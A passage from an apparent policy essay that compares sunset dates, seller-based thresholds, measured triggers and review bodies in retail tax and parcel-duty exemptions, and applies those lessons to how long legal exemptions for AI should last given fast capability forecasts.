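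The European Union has instead set an end date for the charge. Its €3 duty on parcels worth up to €150 took effect in July 2026 and runs until July 2028, when governments are to settle on a permanent rule (BNS, *Muito mokestis siuntų srautą iš Kinijos smukdė kartais, keičia lietuvių pirkimo įpročius*, 2026). France's finance ministry said in August that shipments of small parcels from China to the EU had fallen by 30% to 40%. Colliander (2026), in *Kinapaketen rasar*, cautions that the figure comes from French customs data and that no published EU statistics confirm it.

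Size thresholds work better when they apply to the seller rather than to each order. The $800 limit applied to each parcel, so Shein could have billions of dollars in American sales and still send every order duty-free. South Dakota's threshold of $100,000 counts a company's total yearly sales in the state, so a growing company loses its exemption without a new vote. *Quill*'s physical-presence test had a similar effect by accident, since Amazon lost the exemption in each state where it built a warehouse. But the test also gave Amazon a reason to keep its warehouses away from customers. A sales threshold avoids this problem, although a company can try to stay below it by splitting itself up.

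A trigger ends or changes a rule when some measured condition is met, as the unemployment-linked tax rate in H.R. 10044 would. None of the retail exemptions had one. If Congress had set *Quill*'s protection to end once online sales reached 5% of retail, it would have ended around 2011 or 2012, about six years before it did, because the share was 2.5% in 2006 and 7.7% in 2016. Customs may restore the parcel exemption once it decides that the exemption no longer endangers revenue or helps smugglers. This condition has no numerical threshold, so the outcome depends on the agency's judgment.

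Review by a named body made a difference only when the body had power to act. The 1998 Act created a commission on electronic commerce, which failed to reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations. The 2004 renewal ordered a GAO study, which found at most a weak link between taxing internet access and households' use of broadband, and Congress then extended the moratorium for seven years. Customs, by contrast, could withdraw the parcel exemption by regulation. It dismissed importers' complaints that they had relied on the exemption, because the law had always left it to the government's discretion. Mail-order companies had a stronger reliance argument in *Quill*, and the justices kept the rule partly because of it.

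Because of that discretion, a company deciding whether to invest has to allow for the 2026 Customs rule being either kept or reversed. Customs put the rule into effect on the day of publication and invited comments afterward, and a later administration could reverse it in the same way.

### Twenty-six years and the forecasts for AI

An exemption that began today and lasted as long as *Quill* would end in 2052, but many forecasts place the largest changes in AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that its contributors put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If AI develops that quickly, even a three-year exemption, the length of the first internet moratorium, could last for the whole period in which it mattered. Withdrawing the exemption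 once AI was established would be too late for the workers it had helped to displace.

Those forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but employers take longer to reorganize their work. If offices take 15 years to change, an exemption meant to help AI early on could keep favoring it over workers long after it needs help. Withdrawing the exemption would then be worth the political fight.

Rules written early, by contrast, may soon need to be changed or dropped. The 1998 Act's definition of internet access needed fixing after six years. Customs proposed two new sets of parcel rules in January 2025 and had abandoned both by June 2026. Colorado replaced its AI act before the original took effect. The evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the mostly software tasks AI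 can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the tasks would be about 32 times as long after 18 months, when most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect, and about 1,000 times as long after three years, the period for which the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws.

Shorter terms reduce the risk that a rule will be out of date, but they also bring back the uncertainty that makes companies wait. A published trigger would let companies plan, provided someone measures the right thing. A trigger for *Quill* would have been easy to apply because the Census Bureau already counted online sales every quarter. A trigger for AI would need a regular count of how much work AI does in place of people, and surveys that ask companies whether they use AI don't measure that.
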